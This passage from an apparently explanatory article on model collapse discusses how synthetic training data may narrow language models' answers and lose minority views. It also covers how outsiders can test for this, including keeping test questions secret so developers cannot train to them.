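Developers have commercial reasons to keep their recipes secret, as Microsoft AI does with its full list of datasets. They could still publish results on rare cases, which would reveal much less. They can also run the tests on pairs of internal models that differ only in their data, which outsiders can't do.

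Schaeffer and colleagues suggest describing models by a "model collapse profile" that covers the different ways they can get worse. A release report could include one, listing average loss alongside variety, invented content and performance on rare cases. Parikh's impression is that no measure developers optimise before a release tracks the narrowing he found.

### What outsiders can already run

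Researchers can test OLMo and Tülu at every stage of post-training, and NVIDIA has released both the base and the final version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. They can also repeat the census on every new release, since its results seem stable enough. When Parikh compared the combined answers of 41 models in July with those from September and October, the two sets differed barely more than two random halves of the same replies did. Parikh also wants a public archive of the replies, because companies withdraw old models and researchers can then no longer test them.

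Publishing a test can affect its results, because a developer could train a model to give unusual answers to the 96 published prompts without making it more varied elsewhere. Parikh predicts that models released after his paper will give more varied answers, or say "serendipity" less often, than the earlier trend suggests. A monitoring group could guard against this by keeping some of its questions secret and replacing them regularly.

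For values, the group would need questions that differ from those in the census, and help from people who know the rare answers. Orthodox rabbis could check whether a model correctly states the objection to brain death, and heart specialists could check whether it mentions patients who must limit their fluids. These checks don't depend on any disclosure, and they could show whether a product omits such content, though not whether synthetic data is the reason.

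### Results that should change minds

Someone who doubts that model collapse matters in practice should change their mind if minority answers become rarer as the synthetic share rises, in matched models with the same average loss and across several training runs. The evidence would be strongest if the models no longer gave those answers even when asked for them specifically. But answers that still appear on request should count too if the people who need them wouldn't know to ask, as with a warning for heart patients. A lower diversity score alone isn't enough, since it may reflect fewer mistakes.

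If minority answers stay equally common over five generations with a third to a half of the training data synthetic, that should ease worries about harmful narrowing, provided the test was large enough. Ruling out a drop in their share of replies from 2 to 1.6 percent takes about 17,000 replies per model, or 85 replies to each of 200 questions.

If synthetic textbooks written from scratch left out minority views but rephrased pages kept them, developers would have a reason to change the type of synthetic text rather than the amount. If the models trained only on human text became just as narrow after post-training, the loss would be real, but removing synthetic text from pretraining would not prevent it.
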